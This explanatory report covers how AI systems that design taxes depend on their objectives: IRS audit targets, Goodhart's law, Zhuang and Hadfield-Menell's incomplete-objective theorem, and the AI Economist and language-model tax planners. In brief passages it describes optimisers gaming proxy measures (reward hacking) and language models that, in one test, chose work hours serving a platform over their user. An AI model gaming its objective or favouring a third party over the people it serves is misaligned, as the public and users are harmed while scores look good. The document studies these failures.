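| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | It leaves out effort, luck and need |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | It ties (2, 5, 5) with (3, 3, 6), which other indices separate |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with things it shouldn't? | It improves when rich people hide income |
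| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't use? | It should help to predict which taxes people call unfair |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the idea? | Most people judge gaps from luck and from work differently, but it can't tell them apart |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Officials may raise rates that mainly drive income into hiding |

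A measure with these faults can still be useful for tracking a country's incomes over time, but the faults matter more once an optimiser searches for taxes that score well on it.

Better measurement can't settle every dispute about a measure. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that such a program can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were using different ideas of fairness, and that the mathematics hid this from the people the program affected.

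In tax policy also, a statistician may be able to help settle a disagreement about whether income or spending is the better guide to living standards, but not one about whether taxes should depend on living standards or on what people deserve.

### How the choice of target changes who gets audited

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on a choice of measure that sounds purely technical. The researchers examined about 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) carried out on them. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated each person's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it, and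 checked this against North Carolina voter records that include race.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers, even those who owe no tax. Audits of this credit also fall heavily on the poor. Using tax data for 2014, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) attributes at least about half of a spike in audit rates among the lowest-income taxpayers to EITC eligibility checks.

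Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates in the researchers' main breakdown. Over 70% came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. Other breakdowns put this share between 32% and 83%.

The IRS selected most of these returns automatically, without using race. Unpaid tax didn't explain the difference either, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

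A large part of the explanation was that the IRS's main program for selecting EITC claimants to audit looked for excessive credits, such as those claimed for a child who mostly lives with someone else. Claimants can also underpay by hiding income, for example from a business. To estimate the effect of choosing other targets, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, in which examiners had checked almost every line of the return. They simulated several selection rules that each selected the same share of EITC claimants for audit as the IRS did.

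| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Highest predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest true excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Highest predicted unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Highest true unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

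No tax office could use the rules based on true amounts, because it learns those amounts only by auditing people. These rules help separate the effect of the target from the effect of bad predictions.

Changing the target from excess credits to all unpaid tax reverses the racial gap. Claims for ineligible children lead to large corrections to credits, and about 27% of Black claimants made such errors, compared with 16% of others. One likely reason is that people can't claim the child of a partner they live with but haven't married, even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people, disproportionately not Black, who hid enough business income to appear to qualify for the credit.

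Both targets ignore race and aim to catch people who pay too little, so someone drafting an objective could easily have treated them as interchangeable. Neither leads to equal audit rates. An official who thinks audits should follow the amount people owe would prefer the broader target, but its predictions would lead the IRS to audit Black claimants less often than their true unpaid tax would justify. Prediction errors have the opposite effect under the narrower target, widening the gap in audit rates from 1.1 percentage points when the rule uses true excess credits to about 1.75 points when it uses predictions. Incomplete data may contribute to the wider gap, since the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father.

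Audits under the narrower target are also cheaper. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Switching to the broader target would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93%. This would make the audits nearly ten times as expensive, but the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

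Some of the cheapest audits end with the IRS refusing the credit because the taxpayer didn't reply to a letter. Failing to reply doesn't prove that someone was ineligible, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. If the IRS measured success by the value of the credits it refused, it would count these refusals as successes.

The researchers built their own selection models because the IRS keeps its models confidential. Their simulation of the narrower target produced audit rates close to the actual rates for both groups, which is good evidence that the target explains much of the gap. They did not work out which target would be best overall, which would depend on other goals such as deterring cheating.

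### When income no longer shows what people want

Income could become a worse guide to welfare if people let AI agents choose their work. The usual formula for the best top tax rate assumes that earning slightly less leaves people almost no worse off, because they choose their own hours. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) shows that this assumption fails when an agent chooses by a rule that the government can't see.

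Two hypothetical couriers each let an agent schedule 45 hours of work a week for them and keep $12 an hour after tax. The first is exhausted and would give up $15 to avoid the last hour. The second would give up only $9 and wants more work. After a small tax rise, both agents cut the schedule by an hour. Apart from the tax itself, the first courier is about $3 better off and the second about $3 worse off, but the tax office sees the same income and the same response from both. Zhang and colleagues call such income welfare-opaque. They prove that a tax change can affect people's welfare differently in two economies with the same preferences, abilities, incomes and responses to tax, because the agents follow different rules.

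Their correction adds one term to the standard tax formulas. In the formula for the top rate, it gives

t = (1 − g − a × e × k) / (1 − g + a × e)

where k is what top earners gain from one more dollar of income, after tax and effort, with their gains valued in public money. The average gives more weight to people whose incomes respond more to tax. When people choose for themselves, k is zero, and a welfare weight of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.25 give a best rate of 57%, as before. If agents overwork their users so that k is −0.1, the best rate rises to 61%, because a higher tax also gives people some rest. If agents find them too little work and k is 0.1, it falls to 53%. Even a rough estimate of k would narrow the range, and surveys that ask people how many hours they want could supply one. Letting users overrule their agents would deal with the problem more directly than a tax.

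Zhang and colleagues also tested how five language models choose weekly hours for imaginary workers from a menu that gave each option a score. When told to act as a personal assistant and pick the highest score, the models did so in all 450 runs. In other runs, the prompt added the goals of a platform that wanted more work done. Claude still picked the highest score in 711 of 720 runs. A small GPT model chose longer hours in 196 runs and shorter hours in 11. Qwen chose longer hours in 132 and shorter hours in 92, so its average changed by only 0.15 hours a week, and a tax office that knew only that average would think Qwen was harmless even though it often chose badly for the worker.

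In a follow-up test, the models put the best option first in all 89 valid answers when they were shown each option's score, but in only 26 of 90 when they were shown just the formula for calculating it. This result is relevant to any ministry that plans to give a model its objective as a formula. The recommendations show that models can differ greatly in how they handle the same conflict between a user and a platform. The workers were invented, however, so the recommendations don't show that agents have already distorted anyone's income.

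### Goodhart's law, step by step

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships tended to break down when policymakers used them for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or machines try to maximise the measure.

Suppose a ministry divides 10 units of money between cash payments, m, and public services, v. It measures the cash but not the services. The true value of a budget to the public is √m + √v, so each extra unit of either adds value, but less than the one before.

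| Cash (m) | Services (v) | Ministry's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The ministry starts with 2 units of cash, and an optimiser raises the score by moving money out of services. At first this helps, because people are short of cash and have plenty of services. At 5 units of cash, the last unit of each is worth the same. Past that point every increase in the score does harm, and beyond 8 units the public is worse off than at the start. The optimiser keeps going until the services are gone, because each unit it moves still raises the score.

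Checking the measure against past data wouldn't have revealed the problem. If earlier budgets had between 1 and 4 units of cash, ranking them by cash would have given the same order as ranking them by true value, and a statistician would reasonably have approved the measure. The optimiser then went beyond the range in which anyone had tested it.

The measure can also improve without any real change. When a system causes this by exploiting a loophole in its objective, computer scientists call it reward hacking. Suppose three people have incomes of 3, 3 and 6, and the richest responds to a higher tax by hiding 2 units abroad. Reported incomes are now 3, 3 and 4, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0.07. An optimiser that uses reported incomes would record a large gain in equality, although the richest person is as rich as before.

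Random errors cause a subtler problem. Suppose a ministry's model estimates the benefits of many equally good taxes, with independent errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of $1 billion. On average, the best-looking of 10 taxes will seem about $1.5 billion better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about $3.2 billion better. So the more taxes the ministry compares, the more it will tend to overestimate the one that looks best. The search will also tend to favour unusual taxes, because the model has less data about them and so makes bigger errors, including bigger overestimates.

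### How much damage an incomplete objective can do

In the cash example, the damage stops when the services run out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it has no limit. Their model, first published in 2020, describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose score includes only some of them. Their main theorem depends on these assumptions:

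- More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any measured attribute raises the machine's score.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so cutting one always makes room for more of another.
- The machine keeps going until its score is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.
- Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction is impossible or makes things worse overall.
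- At least one unmeasured attribute can fall very low.

Under these conditions, the person's welfare ends up below any minimum they choose, as long as the unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. This is because, among all possible states of the world that meet the minimum, one has the highest score, and the machine can still improve on it. It can cut an unmeasured attribute, which doesn't affect the score, and use the resources to increase a measured one, which raises the score. The new state scores higher than any state that meets the minimum, so a machine that keeps improving its score must eventually push welfare below the minimum.

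Whether the loss has a limit depends on how bad it is to run out of something. If the true value of the budget were log m + log v instead of √m + √v, that value would fall without limit as services approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a video site that cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Optimising a measure of any two of these eventually left the site worse off than at the start.

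The assumption about competing resources doesn't always hold for tax and spending. If closing nurseries forced parents to give up their jobs, incomes would fall, which would count against closing them even in an optimiser that measured only incomes. The theorem applies best to things that don't help produce what the ministry measures, such as the care of people who will never work again.

A proxy is safe in this model if the machine can't change anything that the score leaves out. Suppose administration wastes 1 of the ministry's 10 units and the machine isn't allowed to change services. It can then raise cash payments only by cutting waste, so every gain in the score is real. But somebody has to protect services that the ministry doesn't measure and think of everything else that needs protecting.

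### More measures, frequent updates and weaker optimisers

A ministry could respond to Goodhart's law by measuring more things, which reduces the damage but may not prevent it. Suppose people care about four services, and a budget of 12 is divided among them as 6, 4, 1 and 1. If the budget's true value is the sum of the square roots of these amounts, it is 6.45. Optimising for only one service cuts the value to 3.46, for two to 4.90, and for three to 6.00. Only optimising for all four improves on the original budget, raising the value to 6.93.

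Including a rough measure of a goal can be much better than leaving the goal out. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study systems that make yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, using estimates of both profit and welfare. They prove that errors in the estimates can't reduce the combined objective by more than the weighted average size of the errors. If the two goals have equal weight and the estimates are wrong by $10 and $40 on average, the combined objective falls by at most $25 per applicant, because a wrong estimate changes a decision only when the true stakes are smaller than the error. With data on about 40,000 YouTube videos, they found that including an estimate of quality could raise average quality substantially while barely reducing viewers' engagement.

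Based on this result, the ministry can usefully check whether its estimates are accurate for everyone its decisions could affect. The guarantee also assumes that the decisions don't change the quantities being estimated. That assumption is reasonable for a single round of loans but not for a tax, because people respond to a tax by changing their work and their tax returns.

Extra measures can also help people notice problems. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has warned that the IRS may miss chances to find the riskiest returns unless it considers more performance measures when it reviews its automated audit selection. But if the ministry adds those measures to the objective, it has to weight each one, and choosing the weights raises the same disputes about values.

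Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory best supports the remedy of updating the objective frequently. At each step, the person tells the machine to increase whichever attributes matter most then. In the cash example, the ministry would start by measuring cash, because people are short of it, and would stop the machine at 5 units, when services matter just as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this always helps if the machine moves slowly compared with the updates and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful machine could destroy a large amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in its score. If a machine might do that, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

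Governments don't always update their methods quickly. Elzayn and colleagues found similar racial gaps in audits of returns from 2010 to 2018. The head of the IRS acknowledged the problem in May 2023, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. In the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the subcommittee welcomed a new way of scoring Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns but said it couldn't yet tell whether the change would reduce the gap. When the inspector general reported in May 2025, the IRS had tested two new selection models and cut its EITC audits, but it still had no results. An optimiser that could redesign a tax every week would change it far faster than anyone could check the effects.

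The ministry could instead optimise less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several studies of this idea. In one, from 2022, Gao and colleagues trained language models to score well on a learned measure of quality, and scored the answers with a second model that stood in for human judges. As training went on, the second model's scores rose and then fell, as the budget's true value does when the ministry keeps adding cash.

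Another proposal, by Jessica Taylor in 2016, is to choose at random from among the highest-scoring options instead of taking the top one. Suppose a ministry's officials write 1,000 draft taxes whose hidden harm averages $10 million, or $10 billion in total. The draft with the highest score could be responsible for all $10 billion. If the ministry instead picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring drafts, the expected harm is at most $100 million, because the harm across those 100 drafts can't total more than $10 billion. But the ministry will usually miss the best draft, and the limit on expected harm depends on how harmful the officials' drafts are on average.

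The ministry can't tell from a limit on optimisation whether to add or cut cash. If it starts with 2 units of cash, it can add up to 6 more without leaving the public worse off. If it starts with 6, adding even one unit lowers the true value from 4.45 to 4.38. To know which situation it is in, the ministry has to find out how much people value the services it doesn't measure.

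## What AI tax designers have been told to maximise

Researchers have given several AI systems an objective and let them design taxes for simulated economies. Most of these projects call the objective social welfare or something similar, but they use different formulas, which favour different taxes. Much of the work builds on the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce first presented in 2020.

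### Workers and a planner that learn together

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, placed four or ten simulated workers on a small map with wood and stone. Workers can gather these materials, trade them, or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. They learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. Each worker's reward comes from their utility,

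u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is their coins, L is their total effort, and η (eta) determines how quickly extra coins lose value as a worker gets richer. Nobody programmed the workers to specialise, but the most skilled ones learned to buy materials and build, while the others gathered and sold.

A planner learns at the same time. It sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, choosing from 21 rates between 0% and 100%, so it has about 1.8 billion possible schedules. It can change the rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see incomes and trades but not skill.

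Training the workers and the planner together can fail. If taxes are high while the workers are still inexperienced, their earnings don't make up for the effort of working, and they may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first and then introduced taxes gradually. They also kept the planner's choices random for a while so that the workers learned to respond to many tax schedules.

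They checked the method in a simpler economy, where 100 workers choose their hours once and don't trade. A formula that Emmanuel Saez published in 2001 gives the best tax in that setting at every income level, and it includes the earlier formula for top rates. The planner found nearly the same schedule, which is good evidence that the search works.

### What the planner's objectives reward

The researchers trained separate planners on two objectives. One is a weighted sum of utilities,

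weighted utility = w1 × u1 + … + wN × uN

where N is the number of workers and the weights add up to 1, with each w proportional to 1/C. If one worker has 100 coins and another has 400, the poorer worker's utility counts four times as much. The other objective multiplies equality by productivity,

equality × productivity = (1 − G × N / (N − 1)) × (C1 + … + CN)

where G is the Gini coefficient. The part in the first brackets is equality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as in the two-worker economy, and the part in the second is the total number of coins.

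Weighted utility can fall when one worker gains and nobody loses, so an optimiser could reject a change that harms no one. If η is 0.5 and effort is ignored, workers with 100 and 400 coins have utilities of 18 and 38, and the weighted score is 22.0. If the richer worker's coins rise to 1,600 and the poorer worker's stay the same, the score falls to 21.5, because the richer worker's weight falls by a larger factor than their utility rises. In the simulation, a richer worker also pays more tax, which everyone shares, so this flaw may rarely have affected the results.

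Multiplying equality by productivity sets an exchange rate between them. A 1% rise in equality makes up for roughly a 1% fall in output, so raising equality from 0.5 to 0.6 justifies losing up to a sixth of all income. No economic theory requires that rate. In the two-worker economy, the plain product is highest at a tax of 37.5%. An official who cares more about output could use the square root of equality instead, which lowers the best tax to 17%. One who cares more about equality could square it, which raises the best tax to 58%, although both workers would be better off at 44%.

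As in the two-worker case, the product gives no weight to the richest worker in a group of any size. Among four workers, each coin counts 2 if it belongs to the poorest, 1.33 for the next poorest, 0.67 for the one after that and nothing for the richest. Moving money from the richest worker to anyone else therefore raises the planner's score, even if most of the money is lost in the transfer.

In the two-worker economy, the AI Economist's two objectives are both highest at a tax of 37.5%. This is a coincidence of the wages. If the higher wage is 2 instead of 3, the best tax is 28% under weighted utility and 17% under equality times productivity. A ministry that tried both objectives only in the original economy could easily conclude that the choice between them didn't matter.

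### Higher scores and a strange tax

Something similar happened in the full simulation. With four workers on the main map, the planner chose similar schedules under both objectives. With ten workers, the schedules differed, and the planner set lower rates overall when it was maximising equality times productivity.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and the Saez tax.

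| Objective | Planner's gain over the Saez tax, 4 workers | Planner's gain over the Saez tax, 10 workers | Saez tax compared with the US schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted utility | over 8% | over 2% | always better |
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | over 8.6% | often worse |

The last column matters most for a ministry. Both taxes existed before the experiment, and which one looked better often depended on the objective. Someone defending the federal schedule could truthfully say that it often beat the economists' formula, while leaving out what the researchers were measuring.

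The planner's lead over the Saez tax seems genuine within the simulation, because the researchers tried many elasticities in the Saez formula and used the one that worked best. That value was about 3, while a standard statistical estimate in the four-worker economy was about 0.87. In the earlier formula for top rates, with an *a* of 1.5 and no weight on top earners, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would cut the best rate from 43% to 18%.

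The mismatch arose partly because the workers trade with each other, which the formula doesn't allow for. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the top builder bought less wood and stone, and prices fell. The two least skilled workers then lost income, although they never earned enough to pay that tax. Saez also derived the formula to maximise weighted sums of utility, which may explain why the planner's lead was larger on equality times productivity.

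With four workers, the planner's winning tax had an unusual schedule, with the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and just above. Compared with the other taxes, it made incomes at least 9% more equal and moved 46% more money from the top builder to everyone else. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulated economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. Without one, a finance minister would have trouble defending such a tax in parliament.

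The high earners in the simulation learned to exploit the schedule by shifting their work between years, without anyone telling them they could. Suppose the rate is 20% on income up to 40 coins, 60% between 40 and 160, and 20% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins every year pays 80 a year, or 160 over two years. A worker who earns 320 coins in one year and nothing in the next pays only 112, because half of the income falls in the top bracket, where the rate is only 20%. The workers didn't do this under the US schedule, where marginal rates rise with income and uneven earnings are therefore taxed more. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, since workers in the simulation can't hide income.

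Even after these losses, the planner collected more revenue than the other taxes did. But many people would call it unfair that a builder can save tax by resting every second year while a gatherer who needs a steady income can't. Neither formula penalises gaming like this except through its effect on people's coins and effort.

### Language models as tax planners

Later projects replaced the planner, and often the workers too, with language models. In *LLM Economist*, a small Llama model plays 100 workers with different skills and personalities, based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old technology founder who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The same model acts as the planner. It receives past taxes and their scores, and can change each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points at a time.

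Its objective is the sum of each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income. This resembles the AI Economist's weighted utility, but the weights no longer have to add up to 1, which makes the flaw worse. Leaving effort and taxes aside again, with η at 0.5, a worker adds 18/100, or 0.18, to the score at an income of 100, but only 38/400, or 0.095, at an income of 400. If everyone became four times richer without working any harder, the score would fall by almost half. Pre-tax incomes stayed fairly stable in the experiment, so the weights probably changed little, but an optimiser with more control over incomes could raise the score by making everyone poorer.

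In one of the two tests, a worker's utility also drops whenever their character is dissatisfied with the tax. The founder, for example, accepts a tax that leaves them at least 65 cents of the next dollar they earn. Opinions about fair taxes enter the score as lost utility, so the result depends on whom the researchers put in the population. If founders replaced some of the teachers, the same tax could score lower, even if everyone's income stayed the same.

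In that test, the planner's tax scored 93% higher than the 2024 US federal rates. A Saez-style tax, which the researchers found by making small changes to the planner's schedule, scored 114% higher. The Saez tax also won the other test, which had three brackets and no dissatisfaction penalty. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports welfare gains relative to Saez taxes. The planner still did well for a small model that had to learn from its earlier attempts, and it gave the Saez method a good starting point.

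The researchers also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and setting taxes that suited them, while the third worker's utility stayed about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won.

*TaxAgent* comes closer to the ministry's vague request. The researchers simulated 50 households over 120 months and scored taxes by equality times productivity. The planner's prompt listed the households' incomes and wealth, along with recent figures for equality and productivity. It asked for tax rates that would create what the model considered "best for society", without telling it to maximise the score.

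For the first 40 months the planner scored about as well as the Saez tax and the US schedule. After that it scored higher, mainly by keeping wealth more equal. Two other language models gave broadly similar results, although GPT-4o's score dipped slightly after month 100. The approach leaves contentious calculations of welfare unstated, though the paper presents it as a way to avoid them. The language model's tax choices still trade productivity for equality, at a rate nobody can inspect. Its high score shows that this trade-off happened to fit the researchers' formula in this economy.

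That formula has its own problems. *TaxAgent* measures productivity by households' wealth, so a family that saves its wages instead of spending them appears more productive. The score also leaves out inflation, which settled at around 8% under the language model's taxes and was lower under the Saez tax. The paper calls the 8% rate healthy.

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler definition of social welfare, the sum of everyone's rewards, and includes tax design among its tests. A reader told only that three AI planners had "increased social welfare" could not tell that one gave everyone equal weight, another gave low earners far more weight, and a third counted people's annoyance at being taxed.

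### One economy, three goals

The clearest demonstration of how much the objective matters is *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026), which simulates the American economy and lets a language model use the simulation to plan policy. The researchers first trained a program to imitate how households in a large survey changed their spending and working hours between 2014 and 2018. They then connected these simulated households to standard economic equations for firms, banks and the government, and adjusted the equations until the results resembled national statistics for 2015 to 2019.

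The planner, a version of the language model DeepSeek, proposed several policies, ran each one through the simulated economy and chose the one with the best predicted result. For comparison, the researchers had the same model choose policies without the simulation. They repeated this for different goals, sometimes letting the planner set income taxes and sometimes retirement ages and pension contributions.

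| Goal | What the planner chose | Effect on the goal | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, through taxes | Lower and less progressive income tax | +8.9% | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| GDP, through pensions | Later retirement, mostly lower contributions | +2.1% | +3.1% | +2.1% |
| Welfare, through taxes | Higher and more progressive income tax | +34.4% | −12.4% | −11.1% |
| Pension fund, through pensions | Contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | +87.1% | −3.4% | −2.5% |

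The planner, the simulated households and the equations were the same in each case. When the goal was GDP, the planner cut income tax, people worked more and output rose. When the goal was welfare, the planner raised income tax, and output fell by enough to count as a deep recession in a real country. Each result was consistent with its goal. In the version of the model that the paper spells out, a household's utility rises with its spending and falls with its working hours, so the welfare measure includes the benefit of shorter hours, while GDP includes only the lost production.

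Each percentage compares the planner with a baseline, the same language model working without the simulation. That baseline's choices may also have changed with the goal, so the difference between two rows doesn't measure how much is lost by switching from one goal to another. Still, the two tax objectives clearly moved policy in opposite directions.

The 34.4% gain in welfare is harder to interpret than the 11.1% fall in GDP, because it depends on where the utility scale starts. A rise in average utility from 10 to 13.44 is a gain of 34.4%, but if 10 is added to everyone's utility, the same improvement is a rise from 20 to 23.44, or about 17%. The same problem affects the 8% gain in the AI Economist's weighted utility and the 93% gain in *LLM Economist*. An official therefore can't conclude that the policy was worth it by comparing a 34.4% rise in welfare with an 11.1% fall in GDP.

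The pension goal illustrates Goodhart's law. Mi and colleagues used the size of the fund as a proxy for whether the pension system could last. The planner increased the fund by nearly doubling the share of wages that people paid in. A larger fund makes pensions safer up to a point, but the objective still rewarded growth beyond that point and did not account for whether young workers could afford the contributions.

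Mi and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in 2020 that temporarily reduced working hours and productivity. When told to maximise GDP, the planner chose tax policies that left GDP 10.3% higher by 2025 than the language model's unaided choices did, a slightly larger advantage than before. This suggests that a simulation is especially useful when conditions are unusual, but the researchers ran only five simulations per case, with one language model.

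### How closely the simulations match real economies

If the simulation predicted real behaviour well, a ministry could at least trust the planner's forecasts and argue about the goals. Mi and colleagues tested their model's predictions more thoroughly than the earlier projects did. Starting from the actual economy of 2023, the model predicted output, consumption and capital in 2024 to within 0.8%. The predicted and actual distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%.

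However, a tax planner mainly needs to know how people will change their hours when taxes change, and the model was much worse at predicting this. Its typical error in predicting changes in a household's working hours was 94% of the normal variation in those changes, compared with about 100% for guessing the average change for everyone. In the survey data, 24.1% of people in the test also reported no working hours, but the model's predictions would put only 7.0% at zero. The forecast that higher taxes would reduce hours by 12.4% therefore depends on the part of the model that fits the data least well.

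Mi and colleagues write that their comparisons between policies don't identify real causal effects. When they simulated a burst of government borrowing, their model and an established economic model both predicted that people would spend more at first, but gave opposite predictions about whether output would rise or fall. They say the comparison can't establish which is correct.

Simulations can give conflicting results for even the simplest policy. Having no tax always produced the highest productivity in the AI Economist and the lowest in *TaxAgent*, where unemployment rose above 10% without taxes, though the two projects measure productivity differently. An official who believed the AI Economist would have to weigh equality against lost productivity, while one who believed *TaxAgent* would expect taxes to improve both and see hardly any trade-off.

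Small details of a simulated world can matter just as much. In some versions of the AI Economist, water divides the map in two and only one half has both wood and stone. Zheng and colleagues varied which workers started in that half. When the planner maximised equality times productivity and the two most skilled workers started there, it taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins less heavily than incomes below 84. When they started in the other half, it did the reverse. Repeated runs on the same map gave similar schedules, so the difference came from the planner adapting well to geography the researchers had invented, not from random noise.

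Larger simulations don't necessarily solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes successors to the AI Economist with up to 10,000 simulated households. Under one of them, a 2025 system by some of the researchers behind the Economic World Model, GDP per person was reportedly four times as high as under the Saez tax and 19 times as high as under the US federal schedule. No change to income tax could plausibly make Americans 19 times richer, so the figure probably reflects the simulated economy more than American taxes. Rawat calls the AI Economist's own results "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of taxes depends on the welfare function and real people can respond in ways the simulation doesn't include.

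Congress didn't write the US tax code to maximise weighted utility or equality times productivity, and Zheng and colleagues say there was no reason to expect the schedule to do so. Real taxes also pay for courts, schools and defence, while these simulations return all the income tax in equal shares. Beating the federal schedule by 93% on one of those objectives therefore doesn't show that the schedule is badly designed.

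In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this research and reach a similar view of its limits. One of them, David Parkes, also worked on the AI Economist. They report that the original study produced marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes, which they think voters would be unlikely to accept. They suggest that simulated workers may respond differently from real people, who use rules of thumb and mind losses more than they value gains. Predicting how people will act under a new tax requires data from people who have lived with it, so it is not enough to train the simulated workers on past behaviour, which developed under the old rules.

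Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such work was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that its researchers didn't consider their policies ready for real use. India's and Indonesia's tax offices, by contrast, turned to AI to help enforce existing taxes. Zheng and colleagues say their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and present the result as an AI system's neutral finding. To make that harder, they released their code and called for full transparency in any policy based on such simulations. Critics could find the objective's formula in open code, but they would still need to notice, for example, that it gives the richest worker a weight of zero.

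## Learning the objective from votes, choices and existing taxes

Most of the AI tax designers described so far maximised a formula that researchers had written. A ministry could try to avoid writing one by having the AI learn what people want from their votes, their country's existing taxes, or their ratings of possible answers. Each method still needs a rule for combining what different people want, and that rule can be harder to see than a written formula.

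### Training a sharing rule to win votes

The best-known attempt is Democratic AI, a project at the AI company DeepMind. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an online investment game that groups of four people played for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player, called the head, received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a sharing rule then divided it among the players.

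The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. Strict egalitarian sharing divides the fund equally. Libertarian sharing gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. Liberal egalitarian sharing pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. Suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

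| Sharing rule | Head gives 5 and gets | Each other player gives 4 and gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each of these rules has a weakness. Under strict egalitarian sharing, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so each player earns more by letting others contribute, and contributions fell as the game went on. Libertarian sharing removes that incentive but preserves the inequality that players start with. Under liberal egalitarian sharing, the head in the example would earn the most by contributing nothing. The actual players in the head role contributed less when the other players were poorer, which left less for everyone to share.

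Training the AI on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 records from pilot games. The simulated players also voted, favouring whichever rule paid them more from the fund relative to their starting coins, because this ratio had best predicted people's votes in the pilots. The AI then adjusted its rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against liberal egalitarian sharing, the strongest rival in a simulated tournament. New people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

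| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian, all groups | 54.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian, most unequal groups | 47.4% |
| People paid to win votes | 62.4% |
| AI trained on rational players | 57.2% |

The AI's rule resembled liberal egalitarian sharing, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It beat liberal egalitarian sharing in groups with equal or moderately unequal coins, but neither rule reliably led in the most unequal groups. The human rivals were former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They were more reluctant than the AI to give richer players a low payout, and they paid poorer players too little for contributing generously.

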